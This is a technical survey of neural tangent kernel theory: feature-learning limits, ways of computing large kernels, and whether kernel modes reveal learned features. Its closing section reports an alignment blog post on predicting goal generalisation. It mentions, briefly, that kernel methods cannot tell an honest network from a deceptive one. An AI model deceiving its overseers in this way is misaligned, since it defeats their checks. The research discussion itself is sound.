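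hᵢ(t) = (initial weights' contribution) − γ₀ Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ rⱼ(s) Φᵢⱼ(t, s) gⱼ(s) ds,

where gⱼ(s) is the gradient at that layer. A matching equation describes the backward pass, with G in place of Φ.

The rest of the theory follows in four steps.

1. At infinite width, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one probability distribution.
2. The kernels of the layers below and above determine this distribution.
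3. Averaging over the distribution gives the layer's own kernels, so all the kernels must be consistent with one another.
4. At each time, the products of these kernels, summed over the layers, give the NTK, which in turn gives the outputs and residuals that the first equation needs.

Gram matrices are not quite enough to describe training. The same initial weights carry activations forwards and gradients backwards, so the two signals depend on each other. In networks with more than one hidden layer, two additional sets of functions, called response functions, track this dependence. When Bordelon and Pehlevan left them out, the theory underestimated how much the kernels of deep linear networks change.

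For non-linear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations by repeatedly refining a guess. They start with trial kernels, calculate the outputs these imply, and sample imaginary neurons from the resulting distribution. They then follow each neuron through training, average over the sample to get new kernels, and mix these with the old ones. A network with three hidden layers needs about 15 rounds. Linear networks need no sampling, because their kernels satisfy algebraic equations.

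For P examples and T time steps, each kernel has (PT)² entries, and the running time grows as (PT)³.

| Examples and time steps | Entries in one kernel | Scale of the running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| 50,000 and 1,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10²³ |

The last row corresponds to 1,000 steps on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Training an actual network takes less compute unless its width is much greater than PT.

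Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore tested the theory on small problems. They trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons on ten CIFAR-10 images, and the predicted loss, kernels and distribution of activity across neurons all matched the real network. At other widths, the predicted and actual kernels agreed almost perfectly from about 500 neurons upwards. They also trained a linear network with five hidden layers on 100 examples at γ₀ = 1. The full theory tracked the loss, but a fixed kernel did not, with or without a small correction.

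For a two-layer linear network with white inputs, the theory reduces to one equation. If the target has size y and the remaining error has size e, then

de/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − e)²) e.

With γ₀ = 0, the error decays exponentially, as it does under a fixed kernel. With γ₀ = 3 and y = 1, the rate at which the network reduces an error of a given size rises by a factor of 3.2 during training. The feature kernel grows only along the targets, as in silent alignment.

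The derivation relies on physicists' methods that are not fully rigorous. It also assumes that the amount of data P and the length of training T stay fixed while the width goes to infinity, so it may fail when either is comparable to the width.

### The Bayesian counterpart

Bayesian theories replace gradient descent with a probability distribution over weights, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the data and are likely under the initial distribution. These theories describe the trained network but not how the network changes during training.

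The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer of N neurons and one output. For fixed output weights, the possible functions follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance qK, where K is the input gram matrix and q is the average squared output weight. Before training, q is close to 1. After an exact fit to P examples, the most likely q in a large network satisfies

q² − (1 − P/N)q − (P/N)ρ = 0,

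where ρ = yᵀK⁻¹y/P is about 1 for targets of the size that the initial network would typically produce. If ρ = 4, then q is 1.03 with a hundred neurons per example but 2 with one neuron per example. Li and Sompolinsky developed this idea for deep linear networks in 2021 under the name of kernel renormalisation.

A common factor q cancels out of the kernel regression formula, so here it changes the uncertainty of the predictions but not their average. Feature learning that improves the average prediction must also change the kernel's shape. In adaptive-kernel theories, such as Seroussi and Ringel's work on convolutional networks, this reshaped kernel is the solution to self-consistent equations, much as it is in Bordelon and Pehlevan's work on gradient descent.

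### Do finite networks follow the infinite-width equations?

The equations take too much computation to solve for realistic datasets, but it is easier to test their prediction that making networks wider should change almost nothing if they are already close to the infinite-width limit. Comparing widths requires a suitable scaling, such as the maximal update parameterisation (µP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that hidden representations change by a similar amount at every width.

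In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under µP, mostly without repeating data. The table gives the approximate width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincided.

| Task | Network | Length of training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, an enlarged CIFAR-10 with 5 million images | residual network | one pass | 128 |
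| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | residual network | four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | transformer | one pass | 4,000 |

Wide networks had similar losses and also gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. Their feature kernels converged too, as did the transformers' attention matrices. These widths are within the range that practitioners use.

On ImageNet and text, narrower networks gradually fell behind wider ones, and the width needed for agreement grew with training time. Random differences between initialisations explain only part of the gap, because averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not match one wide network. Vyas and colleagues traced the rest to the NTK's modes. In the final kernels of their CIFAR-5m networks, the eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay in modes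 with small eigenvalues.

Repeated data also weakened the agreement between widths. In networks trained for many passes on 200,000 images, the training loss still depended on width even in the widest networks, although the test loss converged. When half of a smaller dataset had random labels, the test results also differed between widths.

This is good evidence that a feature-learning limit exists and that some practical networks are near it. But Vyas and colleagues used their widest networks as a stand-in for infinite width and did not solve the infinite-width equations for these tasks, so their results don't show that the limit can be calculated. Bordelon and Pehlevan's experiments with convolutional networks on two CIFAR-10 classes have the same limitation, since they only compared widths of 250 and 500.

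### Outlier eigenvalues and learning rates

The dynamical theory also predicts changes in the weights. The eigenvalues of a random weight matrix's gram matrix fill a continuous range, called the bulk. Training adds outer products of gradients and activations to the weight matrix, and a strong enough addition produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk, called an outlier.

Weak additions do not produce an outlying singular value. Suppose a large square random matrix is scaled so that its singular values lie between 0 and 2. Adding an independent rank-one matrix of strength θ creates an outlier only if θ is above 1, and the outlier is then at θ + 1/θ. For example, an addition of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5, while one of strength 0.8 produces none.

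This formula does not apply directly to trained networks, because their gradients and activations depend on the initial weights they have passed through. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, extended the theory to include this dependence. They solved the mean-field equations, then used the solution to calculate when outliers leave the bulk and where they go. The predictions matched simulations of wide tanh networks that learned a simple polynomial.

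Lauditi and colleagues applied the same method to learning-rate transfer, the practice of tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one. Because the NTK's top eigenvalue limits the learning rate, transfer should work when this eigenvalue develops similarly at different widths. They derived the eigenvalue's growth in deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and amount of data increase in proportion. The growth was nearly independent of width under µP but varied strongly with width under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues. This explains why transfer works in linear networks, but they did not derive the result for non-linear ones.

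In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few outliers separated from a bulk that otherwise stayed the same, and these outliers moved in similar ways at widths from 256 to 2,048. This pattern did not hold on tasks with many outputs. The bulk changed shape on ImageNet, and it changed more in the six-layer GPT-style language models that Lauditi and colleagues trained on four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

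Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the bulk changes because the model has many outputs. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in this case, while one of their typical models had a width of 768. Updates to its weights can therefore point in far more directions than a theory with a few outliers allows. A linear network with many outputs also showed a changing bulk, but they could solve it for only one step of gradient descent.

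### What is missing for a transformer trained on text

Researchers can write down mean-field equations for transformers, but solving them for real training would take too much computation. A kernel comparing every pair of tokens in those four-billion-token runs would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries per layer. Some of the equations' assumptions also fail, so faster computers would not be enough. The equations hold the number of outputs and the length of training fixed as the width grows, but language models have far more outputs than neurons in a layer and train long enough for differences between widths to accumulate.

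Text is a further difficulty because the exact solutions for linear networks use white inputs and the theory of learning-rate transfer uses random ones. The general equations apply to any dataset, but they require the similarity between every pair of examples. A theory that takes less computation would need a short statistical description of text that keeps whatever matters for learning. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple characterisation of real data distributions.

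## How can the kernel of a large network be computed?

For N data points, C outputs and P weights, the Jacobian has N × C × P entries and the NTK is an NC × NC matrix. Lin gives an example with 1,000 data points, 100 outputs and 100 million weights. The Jacobian has 10¹³ entries, which take 40,000 GB in single precision (4 bytes per number). The kernel needs only 40 GB, but computing it directly takes about 10¹⁸ multiplications, because each of its 10¹⁰ entries is an inner product of two gradients with 100 million entries.

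The full kernel grows with the square of both the number of examples, N, and the number of outputs, C. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) gives the size of the full kernel for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as more than 1.8 terabytes in double precision. For a ResNet-50 classifier and 1.3 million ImageNet images, *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.69 × 10¹² entries and at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a kernel with only one entry per pair of images. A kernel covering all 1,000 outputs would have a million times as many entries.

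### Multiplying by the kernel without storing it

Many questions about a matrix require only its products with vectors. Since K = JJᵀ, the product Kv takes two steps.

1. Compute u = Jᵀv, which is the gradient of a weighted sum of all the outputs, with the entries of v as the weights in the sum. This takes one backward pass over the dataset.
2. Compute Ju, the rate at which each output changes as the network's weights move in the direction u. This takes one forward derivative pass.

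In the two-weight network, the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). For v = (1, 0), the backward pass gives (2, 1) and the forward pass then gives (5, 10), which is the first column of K. According to *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022), each pass takes about as long as evaluating the network. Neither J nor K has to fit in memory, and the data can be processed in small batches.

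Lanczos iteration uses these products to find the top modes.

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1, with one entry for each output on each data point.
2. At step j, compute w = Kqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼ · w.
3. Subtract from w its components along q₁, …, qⱼ. Record the length of the remainder as βⱼ, and divide the remainder by βⱼ to get qⱼ₊₁.
4. After m steps, build an m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal, the β values directly beside the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere.
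5. The largest eigenvalues of T approximate those of K. If s is an eigenvector of T for one of them, then s₁q₁ + … + sₘqₘ approximates the matching mode of K.

The method works because multiplying by K stretches a vector most along the strong modes. Lin uses 2k steps to find k modes, so finding 25 modes takes 50 products with K. Each product requires one backward and one forward derivative pass over the dataset. In the example where the Jacobian takes up 40,000 GB, the 50 vectors take up 20 MB and u takes up 400 MB.

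The number of steps is a rule of thumb, and modes of similar strength take more steps to find. When eigenvalues are exactly equal, Lanczos iteration misses some of their modes. The simplified ten-class kernel, for example, has only three distinct eigenvalues, so the iteration stops after three steps with one mode for each. It therefore finds only one of the nine modes that separate the classes. Starting from several random vectors at once fixes this but takes more computation.

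### Traces and alignments

The trace of K is the sum of the squared lengths of the Jacobian's rows, so computing it requires gradients but no inner products between different examples. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) computed it this way in *Spectral Reach* while training vision and language models, as part of a measure of which modes are currently reducing the loss. The measurements less than doubled the compute and memory needed for training.

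Kernel-vector products can also be used to estimate the trace of K, because the average of vᵀKv equals the trace when the entries of v are random signs, +1 or −1. Hazelden and colleagues use a refinement called Hutch++, which treats the strongest directions separately and therefore works best when the kernel is close to low rank. They use the same kind of calculation to estimate the effective rank and the norm ‖K‖.

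Computing the kernel's alignment with a target takes even less computation. A lemma in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) amounts to the identity yᵀKy = ‖Jᵀy‖², and computing the right-hand side takes only one backward pass. For the two-weight network with targets (3, 6), Jᵀy is (30, 15) and its squared length is 1,125, the same as yᵀKy. The normalised alignment also requires ‖K‖, which can be estimated by multiplying K by random vectors.

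A single number, such as the trace, leaves most of the kernel undetermined. A kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues can have the same trace as one with a single non-zero eigenvalue. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) points out that methods that estimate only the trace cannot recover the matrix without arbitrary kernel-vector products.

### Exact savings from the network's structure

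Sometimes we need every entry of the kernel. In a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the inner product of two weight gradients takes a million multiplications if we treat them as lists of numbers. But the inner product also equals one entry of the layer's gradient kernel times one entry of its feature kernel, and computing it this way takes about 2,000 multiplications.

Novak and colleagues built rules of this kind, called structured derivatives, into software that computes derivatives automatically. The rules also cover convolutions and other common operations. The table uses their formulas to estimate the computing resources needed for a fully connected network with L = 10 hidden layers of width W = 1,000 and 100 outputs, on 1,000 data points. The figures leave out constant factors.

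| Way of computing the full kernel | Main cost | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the Jacobian | N²C²LW² | 10¹⁷ |
| One kernel-vector product per column | N²CLW² | 10¹⁵ |
| Structured derivatives | N²C²LW | 10¹⁴ |

The resulting kernel is exact but as large as before. For one pair of images, Novak and colleagues computed all 1,000 × 1,000 entries, one for each pair of outputs, for ImageNet classifiers including vision transformers. Structured derivatives was often the only method that fitted in memory. For 1,000 images, the same kernel would have 10¹² entries and take up 4 terabytes.

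Language models have so many outputs that even the vectors in Lanczos iteration become long. Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, has 262,144 possible tokens but only 640 neurons in its final hidden layer. Its outputs are Ur, where r is the final hidden vector and U is a matrix that is fixed at any given moment of training. Lin therefore works with K_r, the kernel for r, and multiplies each of its blocks on both sides by the square root of UᵀU. The resulting matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the output kernel, and its modes can be converted directly into the output kernel's modes. For 1,024 pieces of text, this reduces the number of rows from 268 million to 655,360. The conversion is exact as long as the kernel excludes the weights in U.

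Lin also restricts the kernel to the weights of one layer at a time. The full NTK is the sum of these layerwise kernels, and some patterns can be seen only in the separate kernels. In a small transformer without normalisation layers, the eigenvalues from different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so the largest contribution dominated the sum. But a layerwise kernel predicts only the part of the output change that comes from its own layer, and its modes are generally not modes of the full NTK.

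### Replacing many outputs with one

All outputs share one kernel at infinite width, so one shortcut is to compute an N × N kernel for a single output, or for the sum of the C outputs divided by √C. Either choice makes the kernel C² times smaller. For CIFAR-10, this reduces the kernel from 1.8 TB to about 18 GB.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, in fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation, the summed-output kernel approximates the full kernel with a relative error that shrinks as 1/√width. The proof does not cover trained networks. In their measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the difference between the two kernels grew during training, both in their entries and in their largest eigenvalues. The approximation's smallest eigenvalue could be badly wrong even at initialisation. In a convolutional network, the true value was close to zero while the approximation stayed above 0.001.

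Kernel regression was much less sensitive. After 50 epochs of training, the two kernels gave almost identical predictions on 500 test images, and the approximate kernel was usually slightly more accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues could not explain either result. Part of the difference between the kernels may be harmless, since a kernel's overall size does not affect the regression.

The summed-output kernel can still be zero for a network that learns normally. This happens, for example, if the network has two outputs and the second is always the negative of the first, because their sum is always zero. The trace kernel avoids this by computing a separate kernel for each output and adding them up. It takes about C times as much computing as the summed-output kernel, and it still ignores how one output affects another. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and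 colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the trace kernel that also rescales the entries so that every example has similarity 1 with itself.

Engel and colleagues tested the trace kernel by fitting a simple classifier to its entries and comparing the classifier's confidence in the correct class with the network's. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in every experiment. If there are no ties, the classifier and the network ranked at least 85% of pairs of examples in the same order.

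### Compressing the gradients or the data

Random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, reducing each gradient from P entries to a chosen number d. Engel and colleagues use d = 10,240. With suitable scaling, the typical error in an inner product is about 1% of the product of the two gradients' norms. For one output, 50,000 images and 100 million weights, the stored gradients shrink from 20,000 GB to 2 GB.

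The saving in time is smaller, because the projection takes N × d × P multiplications, compared with N² × P for computing the kernel directly. With 50,000 images, the projected version is only about five times as fast. The projected kernel also has rank at most d, so at least 39,760 of its 50,000 eigenvalues are exactly zero. But with 1,000 images, a Gaussian projection typically changes even the small eigenvalues by no more than a factor of about two.

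Mahowald and colleagues instead reduce the number of data points through dataset distillation, which creates a small set of synthetic images that can stand in for the training set. They then reconstruct the kernel from gradients on those images, which takes 20 to 100 times fewer gradient calculations. Combined with random projection and further compression of the gradients, this cut time and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000 on a medium-sized image task, without losing predictive performance. For each class, the reconstructed kernel cannot have more non-zero eigenvalues than there are synthetic images. The method uses one fixed set of trained weights, so it does not show how the kernel changes during training.

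### Small eigenvalues and the inverse

Kernel regression multiplies the target y by K⁻¹, which divides the component of y along each eigenvector of K by the corresponding eigenvalue. Errors in small eigenvalues therefore matter most. An error that adds 0.001 hardly changes an eigenvalue of 100, but it doubles an eigenvalue of 0.001 and halves that eigenvector's contribution to K⁻¹y.

Lanczos iteration is a poor way to find the kernel's smallest eigenvalues, because there are usually thousands of them crowded near zero. Single-precision arithmetic also has a relative error of about one part in ten million, so if the largest eigenvalue is 10,000, eigenvalues below about 0.001 can be smaller than the rounding error.

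Regression can sometimes avoid computing the whole inverse by using the conjugate gradient method, which uses kernel-vector products to find K⁻¹(y − f₀), the one part of the regression formula that involves the inverse. The number of products it needs grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For a ratio of one million, the standard bound guarantees an error below 1% after about 2,600 products. The method can need far fewer products when the eigenvalues form a few tight clusters, and it needs only three for the ten-class kernel. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue also speeds it up but changes the predictions.

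| Shortcut | Top modes | Trace | Small eigenvalues | Regression predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-vector products | yes | estimate | rarely | yes, but can be slow |
| Structured derivatives | yes | yes | yes, with enough precision | yes, if the kernel fits in memory |
| One layer's weights | for that layer | for that layer | for that layer | not for the full kernel |
| One output or summed outputs | unreliable after training | unreliable after training | no | close in tests on CIFAR-10 |
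| Random projection | yes | within about 1% | only if d is much larger than N | approximate |
| Distilled data | yes, if the synthetic data cover them | most of it | no | close on the task tested |

### The largest calculations

The published calculations are large in different ways, and none combines a large model, a large dataset and the full kernel.

| Network | Data | What the calculation covered |
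|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and three other image classifiers | all of CIFAR-10 | summed-output kernel, used for regression |
| BERT-base, a language model | CoLA, sentences labelled as grammatical or not | trace kernel, used to imitate the classifier |
| Gemma-3-270M | 1,024 pieces of text, 64 tokens each | top 25 modes for one weight matrix in each layer |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | text | kernel of the hidden states, without its spectrum |

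Larger datasets can change the findings. When Mohamadi and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the kernels of their convolutional and wide residual networks kept changing until about epoch 150. Fort and colleagues, who used 500 images, found that the kernel became good enough to match full training much earlier.

The largest model in the table is the Pythia network on which Hazelden and colleagues checked their factorisation. Other groups may have used larger models, since the computing needed to find a few top modes doesn't rule out much bigger ones. One kernel-vector product takes roughly as much computing as two training passes over the same data. Finding 25 modes on Lin's 1,024 pieces of text therefore takes about as much as training on 6.6 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a language model normally trains on. The amount of data is a harder limit, because a kernel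 computed on 65,000 tokens contains only the patterns in those tokens, and rare patterns in the training text may not appear at all.

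## Do the kernel's eigenvectors show what a network has learned?

Researchers can compute the top modes of a language model's kernel, but it is less clear what those modes mean. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that two fields define a "feature" differently. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, a feature is a part of the computation that matches a recognisable concept. Deep learning theorists define features through the NTK, and their definition is mathematically precise but hard to interpret. If the kernel's modes matched recognisable concepts, the two definitions would agree.

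### Modes as candidate features

A mode for a single output has one number per data point, as do a neuron's activations and human labels (such as 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for all others). Researchers can therefore compare a mode directly with a known feature by scaling both lists to length 1 and squaring their inner product. The result is 1 if the scaled lists are the same apart from sign, and 0 if they are orthogonal.

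Modes with equal eigenvalues need a different score, because any rotation among them is equally valid. Suppose the true features are the perpendicular vectors u₁ and u₂, but the software returns (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2. Each mode then scores only 0.5 against each feature. The four scores add up to 2, the maximum for two features, so the two modes together span the same patterns as the features.

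There is some theoretical reason to expect a match. In the silent alignment experiments, kernel regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the trained network, so the network's outputs are approximately a combination of that kernel's modes. Lin uses this idea only as motivation because no one has proved it under the conditions of the experiments below.

### A network that adds modulo 29

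Lin, who presented this work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, mostly tested networks whose features other researchers had already identified. An early version of the study used a network that compresses 50 known features into a smaller hidden layer and reconstructs them. The kernel's spectrum dropped sharply twice, first after the number of features the network could reconstruct and again after 50. The top modes matched individual features, but only after Lin rescaled the Jacobian to account for some features counting more in the loss. Lin tried several strengths of rescaling.

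The next network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. There are 841 possible pairs. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons, which square their inputs. It fits its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumps from about 0% to 100% much later, a pattern called grokking.

Andrey Gromov had already found a formula for weights that solve this task, and shown that trained networks use the same method.

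1. The first layer turns a and b into waves, such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), with frequencies k from 1 to 14.
2. Squaring the sum of two waves creates their product. Since 2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β), this produces waves in a + b and in a − b.
3. For each possible answer c, the second layer adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29) over all 14 frequencies. The total is 14 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

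Each family of waves contains 28 functions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Lin found two blocks of 56 modes in the trained network's kernel, each the right size for two families. The maximum overlap with one family is 28.

| Block of modes | Overlap with waves in a | Overlap with waves in a + b | Overlap with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

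The first block also contained the waves in b, and the second contained the waves in a − b. The scores for random vectors match chance, since 56 random directions out of 841 should capture 28 × 56/841 = 1.9 of the 28 waves in a family.

The first block was present before training. The second appeared at about epoch 90, when the network grokked, and Lin saw the same sequence for addition modulo 19, 23 and 31. The second block's modes had begun to line up with the waves well before grokking. The alignment improved fastest near the start of grokking and kept improving afterwards, while the eigenvalues jumped.

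### How much of the match comes from the data?

The first block shows little about learning. The network receives each number as a list of 29 entries with a single 1, so the inner product of two inputs is 2 if they are identical, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. The Gram matrix of these inputs multiplies any zero-mean function of a alone or b alone by 29, so it already has a block of 56 modes with equal eigenvalues. Lin gives a similar explanation for the first block, that the first layer's kernel contains this matrix as a factor, and concentrates the robustness checks on the second block.

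The scores are also weaker evidence of waves than they seem. Every function of a that averages zero is a combination of the 28 waves in a, so any block made of such functions would get the full score. The same is true of the waves in a + b. Since a + b modulo 29 is the correct answer, a kernel with one cluster of examples per answer, like the earlier ten-class example, would also match that family perfectly. The waves in a − b are better evidence for the algorithm, because the answer doesn't depend on a − b but step 2 produces these waves as a by-product.

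Lin also recovered individual waves by rotating the modes within each block to find the patterns that change most smoothly from one number to the next. This is a useful way to display a block, but it adds little evidence about what the network has learned, because the smoothest patterns on a circle of 29 numbers are always waves.

### A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

A one-layer transformer trained on the same task provides a stricter test. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found from such a network's weights and activations that it uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. The modes therefore have to match waves at those frequencies, not just be functions of the right variable.

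In Lin's main run, the network used frequencies 1 and 12, so each family had four waves and the maximum overlap was 4. The table gives the results for the kernel of each weight matrix or pair of matrices. "Separate waves" means a wave in *a* added to the same wave in *b*.

| Weights | Modes | Matching waves | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | 1–5 | separate waves | 3.86 |
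| Feed-forward block, input | 1–5 | separate waves | 3.89 |
| Feed-forward block, output | 1–5 | separate waves | 3.90 |
| Feed-forward block, output | 6–9 | waves in a + b | 3.94 |
| Final layer | 1–5 | waves in a + b | 3.97 |
| Final layer | 6–9 | separate waves | 3.92 |

Random vectors scored at most 0.16.

The match was looser in four more runs with other random seeds. The overlap was 62% to 96% of the maximum for the first three rows, but only 38% to 68% for the waves in a + b in the fourth row. The spectrum also often lacked a sharp drop after the relevant modes, so Lin used the known number of frequencies to choose how many modes to compare. Lin suspects that these networks had not finished training. One of them still had a test accuracy of only 67%.

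Some of these results also didn't require the kernel. In Lin's formulas, the kernels for the final layer and the feed-forward block's output weights are each the gram matrix of the activations entering those weights, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the example. Their modes are essentially what principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which activations vary most, would give without centring the data. Only the kernels for the attention weights and the feed-forward input weights also depend on how gradients differ between examples.

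### Grammar in a language model

No one knows the full algorithm of a pretrained language model, so Lin compared the modes of Gemma-3-270M with grammatical labels for the next word. The data were 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For example, a passage that ends "Lily ran to the" counts as a noun example because the story continues with "kitchen".

For each layer, Lin used Lanczos iteration to find the top 25 modes and compared them with the top 25 principal components of the activations. Lin scored each mode or component by the probability that it ranks a random passage with a given feature above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best mode scored higher than the best principal component on 13 of 14 features.

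Lin repeated the test on three more samples of passages. The best mode scored higher than the best principal component on 14 of 14 features in the first sample, 11 of 14 in the second, and 11 of 13 in the third, where one feature was too rare to include. Each cell below gives the best mode's score, then the best principal component's.

| Feature of the next word | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
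|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.969, 0.930 | 0.966, 0.905 | 0.959, 0.896 |
| Past tense | 0.980, 0.960 | 0.987, 0.965 | 0.973, 0.947 |
| Pronoun | 0.862, 0.776 | 0.796, 0.741 | 0.821, 0.785 |
| Plural | 0.819, 0.781 | 0.848, 0.758 | 0.820, 0.839 |
| Punctuation | 0.890, 0.890 | 0.852, 0.861 | 0.843, 0.859 |

Across all the features in these three samples, the modes' average advantage was about 0.03.

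Using the labels to pick the best mode inflates the scores. Gemma-3-270M has 18 layers, which give 450 modes to choose from. If a feature applies to only 30 of the 1,024 passages, the best of 450 random patterns would typically score about 0.67. That score would be lower for more common features. The actual scores are well above this, so luck in choosing the mode can't explain them. But someone without the labels would not know which mode tracks nouns.

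PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. It picks out the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions affect the output. The kernel uses gradients of the outputs, and the outputs predict the next word, which is what the labels describe. Lin gave both methods the same number of directions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A harder test would compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers train to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary.

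### Would the modes reveal an unknown feature?

All these results are correlations. If a mode separates nouns from other words, weight changes that affect the output on one noun passage also tend to affect it on others. This doesn't prove that the network computes "the next word is a noun" and then uses the result. Interpretability researchers usually test such a claim by changing the proposed feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. Lin does not report such an experiment.

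Changing the weights along a mode's partner direction would not be a good substitute. A small step along that direction, Jᵀv, changes the outputs in proportion to λv by definition, whether or not the mode v corresponds to anything in the network's algorithm.

Lin offers a partial solution to the problem of interpreting a mode without labels. The score Σᵢ vᵢK(xᵢ, x) measures how strongly any input x resembles the mode's pattern. A researcher can start from a random input, adjust it step by step to raise this score, and then look at the result. In the modulo-29 network, a mode for waves in b with frequency k produced an input with k peaks in the part that encodes b. A researcher who knew nothing about the algorithm might have guessed from this that the network uses waves. However, these modes had already been through the smoothness rotation, and the method would be harder to apply to text,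 which can't change in small continuous steps.

### Robust and non-robust modes in image classifiers

Earlier studies of image classifiers used modes to investigate adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the kernel regression formula into one function for each mode,

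fᵢ(x) = κ(x)ᵀvᵢ (vᵢᵀy)/λᵢ,

where κ(x) again lists the kernel entries between x and the training images. Added together, these functions give the full prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe measured how accurately each one classified new images by itself, and how accurate it remained when an attacker altered the images.

They used infinite-width kernels for MNIST and for the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. The functions for the top modes tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. The fourth seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. Many other functions classified images well but failed under attack, and these looked random to people.

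One likely reason is that the weights must move further to fit a weak mode. Fitting an output pattern of size 1 moves them a distance of at least 1/√λ, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue. In a linearised network, an attacker who alters an image can change that part of the output by at most this distance times the size of the change in the image's gradient vector. This limit is ten times higher for a mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the top modes are more robust.

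Tsilivis and Kempe built kernel predictors from only the robust modes, but they could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness.

The modes of an infinite-width kernel can't show what a network has learned, because that kernel depends only on the architecture and the images. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues studied how the kernels of real ResNet-18 classifiers change during training. The modes contained recognisable visual features after adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered images, but not at initialisation or after standard training. A network with standard training also classifies ordinary images well, so it has learned something that its modes do not make visible.

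Loo and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to an intervention. They froze the kernel of a trained CIFAR-10 network, discarded the network's outputs, and trained a linear model on that kernel using only unaltered images. The table compares accuracy under attack.

| How the original network was trained | Original network | New model on its frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | almost 0% | 41% |
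| Adversarial training | 52% | 55% |

The 41% figure varied widely between runs, but the kernel of an ordinary network clearly contained robust information that the network's outputs did not reflect. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network had done most of its fitting early in training, before its kernel became robust. The experiment tests the kernel as a whole, so it does not show which modes carry the information.

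### Predicting a network's preferred generalisation

A more ambitious use of modes is to predict what a network will do on inputs unlike its training data. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 blog post from a training programme for AI alignment researchers, gives the example of a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin is always at the end. The agent could learn to seek the coin or the end of the level. Both goals fit the training data equally well, so which one it learns depends on the network's own bias towards one solution or the other.

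The post treats the NTK as a probability distribution over possible outputs. Apart from a constant, the log probability of a list of outputs y is

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y = −½ Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

so outputs that follow strong modes are more probable. To predict a generalisation, one includes the new inputs in the kernel, tries several possible outputs for them, and picks the most probable. For example, suppose the kernel has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the output on the training point is 1. For an output z on the new point, yᵀK⁻¹y is (1 − z + z²)/0.75, which is smallest at z = 0.5. Kernel regression gives the same prediction.

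The authors plotted the modes for a simple network with one-dimensional inputs, and the later modes were all sine waves. They concluded that NTK theory was not yet very informative about alignment, because an abstract concept, such as whether a network is deceptive, is very hard to express as a combination of sine waves.

A commenter attributed the sine waves to symmetry. The inputs were evenly spaced, and if shifting all of them leaves the kernel unchanged, its modes can be chosen to be waves. This also explains why Lin's first block existed before training. Less regular data could have quite different modes, but the difficulty with deception would remain, because the method assigns probabilities to lists of outputs. It cannot distinguish an honest network from a deceptive one that gives the same outputs on the chosen inputs.

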